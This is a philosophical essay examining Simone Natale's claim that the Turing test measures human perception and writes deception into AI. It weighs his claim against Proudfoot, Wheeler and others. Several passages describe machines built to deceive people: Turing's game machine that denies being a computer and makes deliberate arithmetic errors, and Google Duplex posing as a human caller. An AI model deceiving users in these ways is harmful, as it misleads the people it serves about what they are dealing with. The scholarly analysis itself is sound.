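# Simone Natale's reading of the Turing test as a test of human perception

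## Turing's imitation game and Natale's book

Simone Natale, a media historian at the University of Turin, thinks the Turing test is mostly about people. In *Deceitful Media* (2021), he argues that Alan Turing's game for telling machines from humans makes a machine's intelligence depend on how human observers perceive it. Because the machine wins by fooling someone, he concludes that deception has been part of artificial intelligence (AI) from the beginning. How far Turing's game supports this depends on its rules, which most retellings simplify.

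### The game of 1950

Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, set out the game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an article for the philosophy journal *Mind*. He opens with the question "Can machines think?" but within a paragraph replaces it with a related question that he can state more precisely. To answer the original question, he would have to define "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from common usage, the answer would have to come from an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

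The new question starts from something like a party game. Three people play: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room and may be of either sex. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y, questions them, and must then say which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks about the length of X's hair, and the man, who is X, replies that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that the interrogator shouldn't listen to the other player, but this doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing. The players communicate in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice.

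Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will now decide wrongly as often as before, and he substitutes this for the question of whether machines can think. The man-and-woman game therefore sets the score that the machine has to match. For example, if interrogators mix up the man and the woman in four games out of ten, the machine does well if they also take it for the human in at least four out of ten. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) use this scoring rule, which they take from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They know of no earlier experiment that followed Turing's instructions rigorously.

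Scholars disagree about whom the machine imitates. Taken literally, the passage keeps the woman in the game, so the machine would have to pass as a woman, and a few scholars read it that way. But later in the article Turing gives the woman's part, B, to a man. Copeland, introducing Turing's paper for a 2004 collection, finds the literal reading unlikely for that reason among others. The disagreement matters little for Natale's purposes, because somebody is pretending in either version.

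Turing restricted the game to text to separate physical from intellectual capacities, since he saw no point in penalising a machine for doing badly in beauty contests. The interrogator can still ask about anything. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the player declines), a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and gives an answer that is too low by exactly a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the slip at that point, but a machine that added instantly and perfectly would reveal that it was a machine, and the rules let it do whatever it can to force a wrong verdict. As Copeland points out, it may simply answer "No" when the interrogator asks if it is a computer.

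A machine that loses the imitation game may still be able to think. Turing acknowledges that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that any interrogator would spot it, and he calls this objection a very strong one. He replies only that the objection need not trouble us if a machine does play well. He asks whether "imaginable" digital computers would do well, rather than the computers of 1950, and after refining that question he dismisses the original one, "Can machines think?", as "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

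### The forecast and the two other versions

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of telling the two players apart correctly after five minutes of questioning. He assumed a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, some 6,000 times the figure he gives for the Manchester computer of his day. He therefore expected a win rate (the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human) of at least 30%. This is a fairly modest prediction, since blind guessing would give the machine 50%.

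People often mistake Turing's prediction for the test's pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which played a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test because it had fooled 33% of the judges. Temtsin and colleagues object that the organisers had turned a prediction into a scoring rule. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also treats the percentage and the five minutes as part of the prediction, so someone running the test could set both differently.

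Right after the 70% figure, Turing also predicts that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion will have changed so much that one will be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to ...". This is a prediction about people, and it fits fairly well with Natale's reading. But Turing offers it as a belief about the future, not as the standard a machine has to meet.

Turing also described the game on two other occasions. The earlier version is in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and Proudfoot quotes the passage in full in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. In this version, A and C are both rather poor chess players. B operates a "paper machine", working through a chess program by hand with pencil and paper, because almost nobody had a computer in 1948. C plays against either A or the paper machine, and the moves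 are passed between two rooms. Turing says C may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he is playing, and he had tried something like this himself. He describes the experiment directly after remarking that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind, which is about as close as he comes to Natale's position.

The later version comes from a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing replaces the interrogator with a jury, whose members should not be experts on machines. The jury questions one hidden player at a time over several rounds, and the player is sometimes a man rather than a machine. Turing sets no benchmark.

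The difference between two players and three matters because some people see a human being in almost anything that talks. In the two-player jury version, such a person can call every player human, which helps the machine. In the three-player 1950 version, they must still choose between X and Y, so the habit gives the machine no particular advantage. Temtsin and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer the three-player game. It is also a difficulty for the view that the test measures only the observer's readiness to see a mind, because the 1950 rules partly cancel out that readiness.

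### From the séance to the test

Before writing about Turing, Natale studied the history of spiritualism, the nineteenth-century movement whose followers held séances to communicate with the dead. His first book, *Supernatural Entertainments*, grew out of his doctoral thesis and treats spiritualism as a form of show business. In an interview with Jennifer Jill Fellows for the podcast *Cyborg Goddess*, he explains that people at a séance hear messages in sounds they would ignore anywhere else, such as, in Fellows's example, the creaking of an old house. Natale began to suspect that people who talk with machines similarly hear someone because they are listening for someone.

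His other piece of evidence from the period is the physicist Michael Faraday's investigation of séances in 1853 and 1854. Tables moved at these gatherings, and the sitters attributed this to spirits. Faraday concluded that the sitters were moving the tables themselves, whether they knew it or not, so the thing to study was the people around the table. Natale opened a 2020 lecture at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler with this story, and in the slides for his 2021 talk *Macchine ingannevoli*, he poses the comparison with Turing as a question, "Turing come Faraday?" (Turing as Faraday?). According to Narain's 2024 book review, the same parallel runs through the first chapter of *Deceitful Media*.

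The comparison between Faraday and Turing is good up to a point. Both men turned from a puzzling object to the people observing it. But Faraday's explanation left no role for spirits, whereas in Turing's game a machine in the other room really does produce answers, and some answers are much better than others. A sitter at a séance also usually hopes for a message, while Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two players is an impostor and is trying to catch it. The séance looks more like an ordinary chat with a machine, where nobody is on guard. Natale tells Fellows that people who use ChatGPT are not in a Turing test scenario, because they know they are dealing with software.

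Fellows also raises a more literal link, Turing's reply in his article to an objection from telepathy. Natale finds it interesting that Turing discussed telepathy, but points out that it was one item in a list of objections, so it is weak evidence.

### What the book covers

Natale starts with Google Duplex, a program that Google presented in 2018 by playing a recording of it booking a hair appointment over the phone. The synthetic voice paused and hesitated, and the salon's representative seemed to think she was talking to a person. Some commentators called this plain deception, and others suspected that Google had doctored the recording. Natale thinks both groups were asking too narrow a question. He argues that even when nobody mistakes a program for a human, its designers still draw on people's habits of perception to get a response. He calls this everyday kind of influence "banal deception".

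The first chapter is on the Turing test. According to *The AI of the Beholder*, a review in the journal *spheres*, the later chapters cover early AI research and the design of computer interfaces, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, the social side of everyday software and video games, the Loebner Prize (an annual chatbot contest modelled on Turing's game), and finally voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

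Natale limits the book to what he calls communicative AI, applications that people design to exchange messages with human users. He leaves out robotics, and his argument hardly applies to a program that analyzes medical scans and never communicates with anyone. This limit is sensible, but he doesn't always keep to it. In the introduction he says that deception is as central to AI's functioning as its circuits, software and data, without restricting the claim to communicative AI. The more careful version in the 2021 slides is that when people program AI to communicate with humans, the humans' perceptions and reactions matter as much as the technical features. This version is much easier to defend and is the one worth testing.

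The book appeared before ChatGPT, and in it Natale writes that a program able to pass the test has yet to be created. He maintains his argument in his *Foreword to the Chinese edition of Deceitful Media* (2024), written in August 2023. There he says that the new language models make the argument more relevant, and that the deciding question is whether, how far and by what means computers appear intelligent.

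### Three claims

Natale tends to run together three claims about the test that can come apart.

One reading of the Turing test, the perception reading, is that it measures only how an observer perceives a machine, not what the machine is like in itself. Natale writes in the first chapter that Turing's approach amounts to "defining machine intelligence in terms of how it is perceived by human users". An obvious objection is that Turing introduced the game to avoid settling whether machines can think by asking people for their opinions. A defender of the reading can answer that Turing was rejecting opinion polls, and that a suspicious interrogator with a keyboard is very different from a poll.

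Another claim is that anyone who adopts the game as a standard for AI makes deception part of that standard, because the machine can win only by misleading the interrogator. In the passage just quoted, Natale treats this as equivalent to the perception reading, and it isn't clear that he should. A person might judge a machine intelligent while knowing that it is a machine, and so perceive intelligence without being deceived. A test that requires deception may also still measure a real ability. A forger who gets a fake Vermeer past the experts has deceived them, but he has also shown that he can paint.

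Natale's remaining claim is that Turing's proposal shaped what people in the field went on to build, from ELIZA to voice assistants and language models. He grants that tricking humans was never AI's main objective, but says computer scientists took from Turing the idea that the user's behaviour matters as much as the machine's. Checking this historical claim requires evidence of what those scientists read, wrote and made, which an analysis of the 1950 article can't provide. The claim's truth doesn't depend on whether Natale has read Turing correctly, since engineers can take inspiration from a misreading as easily as from a correct reading.

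## Intelligence as something the observer perceives

Natale never sets out the perception reading as a formal argument, but his book and interviews contain something close to one:

1. Turing gave up the question of whether machines can think, because people can't agree on what thinking is.
2. He replaced it with a conversation that ends in a human verdict.
3. So he defined machine intelligence by how people perceive the machine, "rather than in absolute terms".

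In the 1952 broadcast, Turing again declined to define thinking, and said that if he had to, he could offer little more than "a sort of buzzing" inside his head. But Proudfoot reports that he also said he didn't see why anyone needed to agree on a definition. Natale is more pessimistic, telling Fellows that defining AI in absolute terms is "useless and maybe impossible" because we can't know what goes on in another head. He assumes that Fellows thinks much as he does by projecting his own experience onto her, but he can't do this with a machine, a dog or a bat. Turing raises a similar worry against people who deny that machines could think. He argues that if they demand proof of another's feelings, they will end up in solipsism, unable to credit anyone else with a mind.

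Natale also thinks "communication game" would be a better name than "imitation game", since both sides of the exchange contribute to the verdict. The interrogator picks the questions, decides what an odd answer means, and announces who is human.

The Turing test's reliance on a human verdict does not by itself show that intelligence is defined by how observers perceive it. A driving test also ends in a human verdict, and examiners sometimes pass people who can't drive safely, but nobody concludes that being able to drive consists in how examiners perceive you. To reach his conclusion, Natale needs a further premise, either that there is no fact about intelligence for the interrogator to be wrong about, or that there is one but nobody could ever discover it.

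### A modest version and a strong one

In a modest version of the perception reading, the imitation game measures only how interrogators perceive a machine, which leaves open whether the machine is intelligent. In a strong version, a machine's intelligence consists entirely in being perceived as intelligent, so measuring that perception also settles whether the machine is intelligent.

Most of what Natale says fits the modest version. When Fellows asks whether a system could pass the test and not be intelligent, he answers, "Absolutely". Someone who held the strong version would have to say no. In the book's introduction, Natale writes that AI research has produced no intelligent beings, only technologies that people perceive as intelligent. Under the strong version, there would be no difference between the two.

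Other remarks by Natale point the other way. He tells Fellows that even if someone built a truly conscious machine, we might have no means of recognising it, so that "at the end of the day, it will be our perception". The best way to reconcile his remarks is to read them as claims about what we can know, which makes his view a much more sceptical form of the modest version. On this reading, there may be a fact about whether a machine is intelligent, but we can't discover it and have only perception to go on.

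Natale's scepticism causes problems of its own. In the same interview he says we know that no machine has reached an intelligence comparable to ours in every respect, and he likens those who disagree to people who deny global warming. He couldn't know this from perception alone, so he must be relying on other evidence, presumably about how the programs work or where they fail. Such evidence could equally count in a machine's favour.

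The word "only" makes even the modest version too strong. If the same interrogators question two programs, one of which can't keep track of the conversation after three questions, the win rates will differ, and the difference comes from the programs.

### Conduct, evidence and mechanism

Behaviourists think the Turing test examines the machine's behaviour, whereas Natale thinks it examines the interrogator's impression. They hold that thinking is just behaving as a thinker does, and that the interrogator is a means of finding out whether the machine behaves that way. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, traces this reading back to Wolfe Mays, a colleague of Turing's at Manchester who criticised the test in 1952. She takes its best-known statement from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 described the intelligence being tested as a disposition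 to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The 1952 broadcast gives this reading some support, because Newman summed up the test there as one in which "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method, and Turing did not correct him.

Proudfoot thinks the design of the game counts against the behaviourists. Turing scores it by how often the interrogator goes wrong, which can happen because the interrogator is gullible or the programmer got lucky. A behaviourist could have set the machine some tasks instead, with nobody hidden and nobody lying. The objection is good but not decisive, because no list of tasks covers everything that might come up in a conversation, and using a human questioner is a fairly easy way to sample it. The interrogator's perception would then help measure intelligence without being part of what intelligence is.

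In 1976 the philosopher James Moor proposed an inductive reading of the game, on which passing a rigorous test is good evidence that a machine thinks, but further evidence can overturn that conclusion. If the machine later converses badly, for example, we can change our minds. Moor also had an answer to the problem of other minds. He argued that we believe other people think because our theory of why they act as they do includes some inner processing of information, and that we could reach the same belief about a computer in the same way. If Moor is right, Natale has a theory that successfully explains what Fellows says, and is not merely projecting his experience onto her.

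Proudfoot objects that, on Moor's inductive reading, the test shows only that intelligence is some property that success in the game indicates, whereas Turing cared about the nature of intelligence as well as the evidence for it. She also cites his 1952 remark that once we see "the cause and effect working themselves out in the brain", we no longer regard it as thinking but as unimaginative donkey work. The inductive reading is therefore doubtful as an account of what Turing meant, but it seems about right as advice on how to use the test. It also accounts for Natale's answer to Fellows better than Natale's own reading does, because evidence can mislead, so a machine can pass without being intelligent.

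Bernardo Gonçalves, a researcher at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, disputes what Turing gave up. On his realist reading, Turing dropped a badly worded question but kept his belief that the brain is a mechanism whose behaviour a computer could reproduce. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, cites the word "imitation" as part of the evidence. In Turing's mathematics, one machine imitates another by reproducing its behaviour, and nobody has to be fooled. Turing uses the word this way in a letter of June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley. He tells her that any finite computer eventually repeats itself, so in theory it is easy to make one finite machine imitate another, though this method may require an exponentially larger machine.

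In another letter to Worsley from about the same time, Turing wrote that a large and fast enough version of Manchester's Ferranti computer could in principle calculate the behaviour of any mechanism made of neurons, or at least random samples of that behaviour, as long as we can describe neurons statistically. He expected that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what brains and machines can do would fail. He added that the machine would be "another species of the thinking genus" rather than a man.

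These letters make the strong version very implausible as an account of Turing's beliefs, because they never mention an observer. They are weaker evidence about the game, in which the interrogator never sees the mechanism. Turing could have thought both that computers can do whatever brains do and that our willingness to call the result intelligent depends partly on us.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, credits the turn towards the observer to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, rather than to Turing. Weizenbaum published the article "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent" in 1962. Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to converse like a person, and he allowed fifty years for it. Weizenbaum instead wrote a very simple program that used scripted prompts and did no learning, and by 1966 he had shown how readily people attribute intelligence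 to such a program. If Gonçalves is right, the perception reading fits Weizenbaum's question much better than Turing's. But Gonçalves also concedes something to Natale, because he thinks Turing wanted ordinary people as interrogators partly so that a machine's success would mark the moment when the public had come to see machines differently.

### Turing's "emotional concept"

The remark with which Turing introduces his 1948 chess experiment best supports Natale's reading. In a closing section of his report, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing writes that whether we judge something intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the properties of the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little plan, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may therefore disagree about the same object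 because one of them has worked out its rules. Elsewhere in the report, Turing calls the idea of intelligence "emotional rather than mathematical".

This is very close to Natale's view that users' behaviour matters "just as much as" the machine's. But that view gives the machine's behaviour equal weight, and Natale leaves it out when he goes on to define machine intelligence by perception.

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, offers the closest rival to Natale's reading of this passage. In *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, Proudfoot (2014) argues that "emotional concept" was Turing's term for what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one whose correct application depends partly on how observers react. The usual example is colour. On this view, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. A white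 wall under a red lamp also looks red, but it isn't red, because the light isn't normal. Such a theory therefore has to specify which observers and which conditions count.

Proudfoot finds both for machine intelligence in Turing's descriptions of the game. Her criterion is that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, in the actual world and in a game with no limits on the subject matter. The word "average" excludes experts on machines, and the open subject matter excludes specialized programs such as the chess program of 1948. The「actual world」condition deals with a famous counterexample, an imaginary machine that stores a suitable reply for every possible conversation, because such a machine would be too big to build. Newman had made a similar point to Turing on the radio, saying that the Manchester computer could find the best move in chess by going through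 every possible variation, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Proudfoot's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing allowed that a thinking machine might do badly in the game.

Turing's treatment of free will gives this interpretation some further support, because it too gives weight to an observer's reaction in a particular situation. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything. As Proudfoot recounts, Turing turns this into the question of whether a machine can take us by surprise. He admits that his own surprise often shows only that he calculated carelessly. But if a learning machine does something interesting that its teacher hadn't anticipated, he is inclined to say that the machine originated it. The teacher should be highly competent and have no detailed knowledge of the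 machine's inner workings.

Proudfoot and Natale both put the observer at the centre, but they disagree about most of what follows. Natale thinks a machine could pass the test without being intelligent, and calls its apparent intelligence an illusion. Proudfoot builds human reactions into the concept of intelligence, so that appearing intelligent under the right conditions is enough to be intelligent, and is therefore prepared to say that a machine that passes the test thinks.

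Natale and Proudfoot also differ on whether intelligence is real. Proudfoot denies that it is in the eye of the beholder, because Turing's remark implies that a machine's intelligence depends partly on its own properties. But when she first proposed her interpretation, she wrote that no "observer-independent" fact makes a thing intelligent, which sounds much closer to Natale's view. The two statements are compatible if intelligence works like colour. Perhaps nothing would be red if nobody could see, but it is still a fact that tomatoes are red and limes aren't.

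Natale has no equivalent of normal light, so he cannot say that some users judge a machine's intelligence under better conditions than others. He counts the reactions of all users. He observes that different people imagine quite different characters behind the voice of Alexa or Siri, and he regards this as one reason why voice assistants succeed. His approach helps explain why people like these products. For Proudfoot, however, someone who chats contentedly with a companion app and feels understood is a bit like someone looking at the wall under the red lamp.

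### Colour or water?

Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, agrees that Turing held a response-dependence view but thinks Proudfoot has chosen the wrong kind. In *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), he distinguishes two models. On the transparency model, which suits colour, no underlying fact could show the appearance to be wrong. On the reference-fixing model, which suits water, an underlying fact could. People first picked out water as the wet, colourless, tasteless stuff, but the word refers to whatever underlies those appearances, which turned out to be H₂O. A liquid could therefore look, feel and taste exactly like water and still be something else, just as fool's gold isn't gold.

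Proudfoot declines to choose between the two because she thinks the question would be anachronistic for Turing. Wheeler replies that she has already chosen, because she holds that a machine's inner computation is no evidence of its intelligence. Wheeler thinks intelligence is like water. On his view, the interrogator's verdict points to some underlying kind of computation, and that computation determines whether the machine is intelligent. If we later find the wrong sort of process inside the machine, we can withdraw the verdict.

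One of Wheeler's arguments is that the transparency model risks being circular. We can explain redness in terms of sensations of red because having such a sensation isn't itself red. But judging that something is intelligent takes intelligence, so we would be explaining intelligence in terms of something that itself requires it. Wheeler presents this as a risk rather than a refutation, which seems fair.

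Wheeler's other argument concerns the expert who knows how a program works and therefore refuses to call it intelligent. Wheeler assumes that Turing thought the expert was mistaken. On Proudfoot's account, the expert's mistake seems to consist in disagreeing with the amateurs, which is a strange way to be wrong. Wheeler instead takes the expert to be wrong about what the computation amounts to. But the evidence that Turing thought the expert was mistaken is weak. In 1948 Turing says that the two observers will disagree, but he doesn't say which of them is right. In 1952 he even remarks that one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. He also accepted Newman's rule against looking behind the scenes, which would be odd if the answer lay there. The letters to Worsley support Wheeler a little, since they show how seriously Turing took the underlying mechanism.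 Still, the theory Wheeler attributes to Turing is probably better than the one Turing held.

In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot (2022) leaves for a forthcoming paper both her answer to Wheeler and the question of whether intelligence is real on her account. She does answer her other critics. Gonçalves argued in his 2020 doctoral thesis that by "emotional" Turing meant the prejudice that machines could never think, and that an emotional concept in Proudfoot's sense would be "mathematically empty" and useless for building anything. She replies that Turing used the word in several ways. He called some objections to machine intelligence "purely emotional", meaning irrational, but nothing in the 1948 section connects an emotional concept with bias. She also argues that engineers need a way to know when they have succeeded, and that a test can provide this without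 telling them how to build the machine.

Peter Millican, another critic, suggests that Turing may sometimes have expressed himself carelessly, and quotes the logician Robin Gandy's description of the 1950 article as propaganda. Proudfoot points out that Turing wrote the 1948 report for the executive committee of the National Physical Laboratory, an unlikely audience for propaganda.

Proudfoot's reply to Shlomo Danziger matters most for Natale, because Danziger comes closer than Natale does to the strong version of this view. Danziger holds that, for Turing, a machine is intelligent if human society perceives it as intelligent, with no further inquiry needed. Proudfoot answers by citing Turing's scorn for opinion polls and a remark he made in 1952. Turing observed that when a machine manages a task that seemed to require thought, people look at how it did so and decide that they wouldn't call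 it thinking. If he expected people to keep changing what they count as thinking, he is unlikely to have let their perception define intelligence.

### A machine-checked proof

A strong perception reading also has to account for achievements that don't depend on anyone being impressed. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which roughly means we shouldn't expect any fast method to do this in general. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that mechanically checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules.

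Lean's check gives the same result whoever or whatever wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but in doing so they judge the mathematics, not the machine. Even if every mathematician found the system dull, the proof would be just as correct, and the system would still have been able to find it.

One can reply that a correct proof doesn't show intelligence, since a blind search might stumble on one, and that perhaps only a human reader sees anything clever in this one. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. But her claim is about the proof, and other specialists can check it against earlier work. People decide what to call a planet, but their decision doesn't change Jupiter's mass. To defend the strong version, one would have to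 hold that the ability to find such a proof is irrelevant to whether a machine is intelligent, which is hard to accept.

The example is also a problem for the imitation game. A player that produced this proof on request would amaze the interrogator, who would then correctly identify it as the machine. The interrogator would perceive intelligence without perceiving a human being, and the verdict in Turing's game records only whether the interrogator perceives a human being. Proudfoot can accept this, since her criterion implies nothing about machines that lose. The problem is more serious for Natale's argument, because it moves from a verdict about who is human to a definition of intelligence.

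Natale can reply that theorem proving falls outside communicative AI, the subject of his book. That is fair, but it concedes a lot, because he defined machine intelligence in general. "Communicative" also describes a use more than a kind of machine, and Natale himself tells Fellows that the same technology can run a customer service line, search the web or do professional tasks. If one system both chatted with people and proved theorems, its intelligence would depend on its users only while it was chatting. He can still keep roughly the careful version from his 2021 slides, and Moor, Gonçalves and Proudfoot could all agree that people's reactions matter when a machine talks with them.

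## Deception as part of the definition of AI

The clearest deception in Turing's article is the wrong sum among his sample questions, where the player adds 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621 instead of 105721. A person adding by hand would get this answer by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds, which turns the 7 in the hundreds place into a 6. Turing never says whether a man or a machine gave the answer.

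Later in the article, Turing answers the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. He says that a machine programmed for the game would introduce mistakes into its sums "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". The mistakes have to be of the right sort, and he thinks a mechanical fault would probably show itself in a badly chosen one.

Natale draws a conclusion about the whole field from this. *The AI of the Beholder* quotes a passage in which he describes the interaction in the test as "shaped by trickery" and takes the test to include "lying and deception in the mandate of AI". He makes the claim at different strengths. In the book's introduction, he writes that Turing set up deception as "a likely outcome" of interactions between people and intelligent computers, which the arithmetic example easily supports. He also calls deception a "constitutional element" of AI technologies.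 His essay from the same year, *Artificial intelligence and gullible humans*, goes furthest and places deception in "the very essence of what AI is". This strongest claim needs more support than the fact that a machine has to mislead someone to win one particular game.

### Human or intelligent?

An interrogator who loses the game falsely believes that the machine is human. The interrogator may also believe that the player is intelligent, and nothing in the rules makes that belief false. In the arithmetic example, the machine can add perfectly and can also select the wrong answer that a hurried person would give. It shows only the wrong answer, so the interrogator, if anything, underrates its ability.

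Turing describes a version of the game in which nobody needs to be deceived. Without player B, the game becomes a viva voce, the oral examination that teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner asking a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the poet's sonnet. The poet replies that it wouldn't scan. Geoffrey Jefferson had denied that a machine could equal a brain until it wrote sonnets from felt emotion, and Turing asks what he would say if a sonnet-writing machine could answer like this. The imagined examiner knows that he is questioning a machine and asks equally searching questions.

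Natale is right that the imitation game requires trickery, but the trickery is about who is human. For deception to be part of the definition of machine intelligence, the interrogator's belief that the machine is intelligent would also have to be false.

### An illusion of intelligence

In a note, Natale cites a traditional definition of deception as causing people to believe what is false. The belief that a machine is intelligent can be false only if there is some standard of intelligence apart from perception. If a machine is intelligent whenever people perceive it as intelligent, nobody who perceives it that way is mistaken.

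Natale nevertheless says both that perception defines machine intelligence and that AI gives us an illusion of intelligence. In the abstract of a talk on his book, he describes AI as technologies that provide a "convincing illusion of intelligence" and argues that AI resides "also and especially" in the perception of its users. He also told Fellows that a machine could pass the test without being intelligent.

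Proudfoot doesn't have this problem, because on her criterion a machine that appears intelligent under the right conditions is intelligent. Wheeler can talk of illusions, because he thinks there is an underlying kind of computation that a convincing machine might lack. His model also allows for the opposite mistake, which he illustrates with the philosopher Crispin Wright's example of a tiny sample of H₂O in Siberia that is water but never looks or feels like it. Natale accepts that both kinds of mistake are possible, since he thinks we might also fail to recognise a conscious machine. This puts him much closer to Wheeler than his definition suggests.

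Natale's standard for calling present systems an illusion is less clear. He describes "strong" AI, the goal that some researchers pursued, as machine intelligence "practically indistinguishable from human intelligence". This standard is awkward for him, because a machine that nobody could tell from a person would meet it, and its intelligence would then be real. In the interview he sets a higher standard, an intelligence comparable to ours in every respect, but a machine could fall short of that and still be intelligent in many respects. The review *The AI of the Beholder* raises a similar worry and suggests that equating intelligence with human thinking is "no less an illusion".

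One possible reply in Natale's work is that deception isn't all or nothing. He takes this idea from the philosopher Mark Wrathall and illustrates it with a walk in the woods, where he mistakes a bush beside him for a deer. He counts this as deception, and points out that the same readiness to find patterns might have alerted him to danger on another occasion. Wrathall concludes that it "rarely makes sense" to say that someone perceived either truly or falsely.

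This is a good account of why people make such mistakes, and it carries over to chatbots. Someone who perceives a mind behind fluent sentences is relying on a habit that works very well with other people. But the example depends on there being a fact about what was in the woods, and Natale tells us that it was a bush. A walker who isn't sure can also go closer and look, much as an interrogator can ask a harder question. If Natale thinks we can never get close enough to find out whether a machine is intelligent, he needs an argument beyond the deer example.

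In a later article, *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) writes that his view of perception "does not deny the existence of an external reality". Following the cognitive psychologist Donald Hoffman, he argues that our perception can "lie" and still be useful. This commits him to facts about bushes, but he doesn't say whether intelligence is also part of external reality. He should stop defining machine intelligence by perception if it is, and stop calling it an illusion if it isn't.

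Natale could keep most of both claims by treating AI as something like stage magic. A conjuring trick succeeds only if the audience seems to see something impossible, even though it is an illusion. Similarly, "AI" could be a name for products that people build to seem intelligent, whether or not they are. He comes close to this view when he writes that computing technologies draw on users' psychology "in order to create 'AI'", putting the last word in quotation marks.

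Natale's reading is consistent, but it defines a type of product, whereas Turing asked about thinking. Anyone who says that the intelligence of such products is an illusion still has to show that the products aren't intelligent, and facts about the audience can't establish that.

### Users who know it is a machine

Most people who open ChatGPT know that it is software, so they do not hold the false belief at the centre of Turing's game. Natale thinks banal deception remains, because everyday design features still lead these users to respond socially. As Natale notes, studies of human-computer interaction consistently find that users apply social norms to computers even when they fully understand the difference between computers and humans.

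ChatGPT's use of "I" is one of Natale's examples. Fellows suggests to him that it could just as well refer to itself as "this software program". The word "I" gives the impression of a self, and designers disagree about whether chatbots should use it. The same question came up in 2021 about NASA's Perseverance rover. Natale recounts that NASA's press office wrote the rover's Twitter updates from Mars in the first person. Some people asked whether this was an honest way to inform the public, though presumably very few of them thought the rover was writing the tweets.

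Another example is the way chatbots display a reply one word at a time. Natale credits this observation to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who thinks the choice helped make ChatGPT successful. This looks like a later version of Turing's thirty-second pause before giving a sum, but that pause would conceal the computer's speed. The chatbot's display is roughly accurate because a language model produces text piece by piece, although the designers could have held the reply back until it was complete. If the display misleads anyone, it does so by suggesting that a person is typing.

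For users who know all this, the deception Natale describes in the 2024 article is mostly about relationships. He worries that subtle cues encourage people to treat a system as an "authentic" social partner when, in his view, it is incapable of empathy. Treating a system this way is different from believing that it is human or intelligent, and needn't involve a belief at all. Filmgoers see movement even though they know that a projector is showing them still images in quick succession. Something similar may happen when a person knows that a chatbot has no feelings but still hesitates to be rude to it.

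Natale now describes Google Duplex, the program that booked a hair appointment by phone, as going beyond banal deception, because Google designed it so that the person answering would take it for a human. This makes Duplex much more like Turing's game, although the salon's representative had not agreed to take part.

Some people propose that an AI system should always state that it is an AI. This rule would forbid a machine from denying that it is a computer, as it may do in the imitation game. But Natale tells Fellows that the rule deals with "just a Turing test scenario", since people who know they are talking to software may still project humanity onto it, as some users of ELIZA did. He calls disclosure a good idea that "might not be enough". He also wants designers to discuss choices such as having software call itself "I", and users to become better at interpreting these conversations.

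This seems right, since a notice corrects a belief and the responses Natale describes don't depend on that belief, but it leaves open whether those responses do harm. Natale says that whether a case is acceptable depends on its outcome rather than the presence of deception. His example is home robots and companion chatbots that people find endearing. This looks harmless, but it would look much worse if the companies behind them used people's affection to influence their political opinions. The owner of such a robot would need to know who was trying to persuade them, and a notice that the robot is a machine doesn't provide that information.

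### Breadth and intention

In the introduction to his book, Natale anticipates the objection that if there is deception in films, friendly voices and ordinary eyesight, it is hard to see what the word excludes. He replies that deception ranges from fraud and lies to cases that people don't recognise as deception. He argues that we can't fully understand the blatant cases unless we study the subtle ones. He also points out that nobody blames a painter for using perspective to make a flat canvas look deep.

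The reply does show that the subtle cases deserve study. Natale observes, for example, that deepfakes, videos in which AI swaps one person's face for another's, persuade people who are used to trusting video to some extent. But a spectrum still has to end somewhere. Natale writes that all modern media incorporate banal deception to some extent, and he includes sound recording, where engineers discard frequencies that people can't hear. Yet someone playing an MP3 is right to think they are hearing a song, so the missing frequencies don't deceive them.

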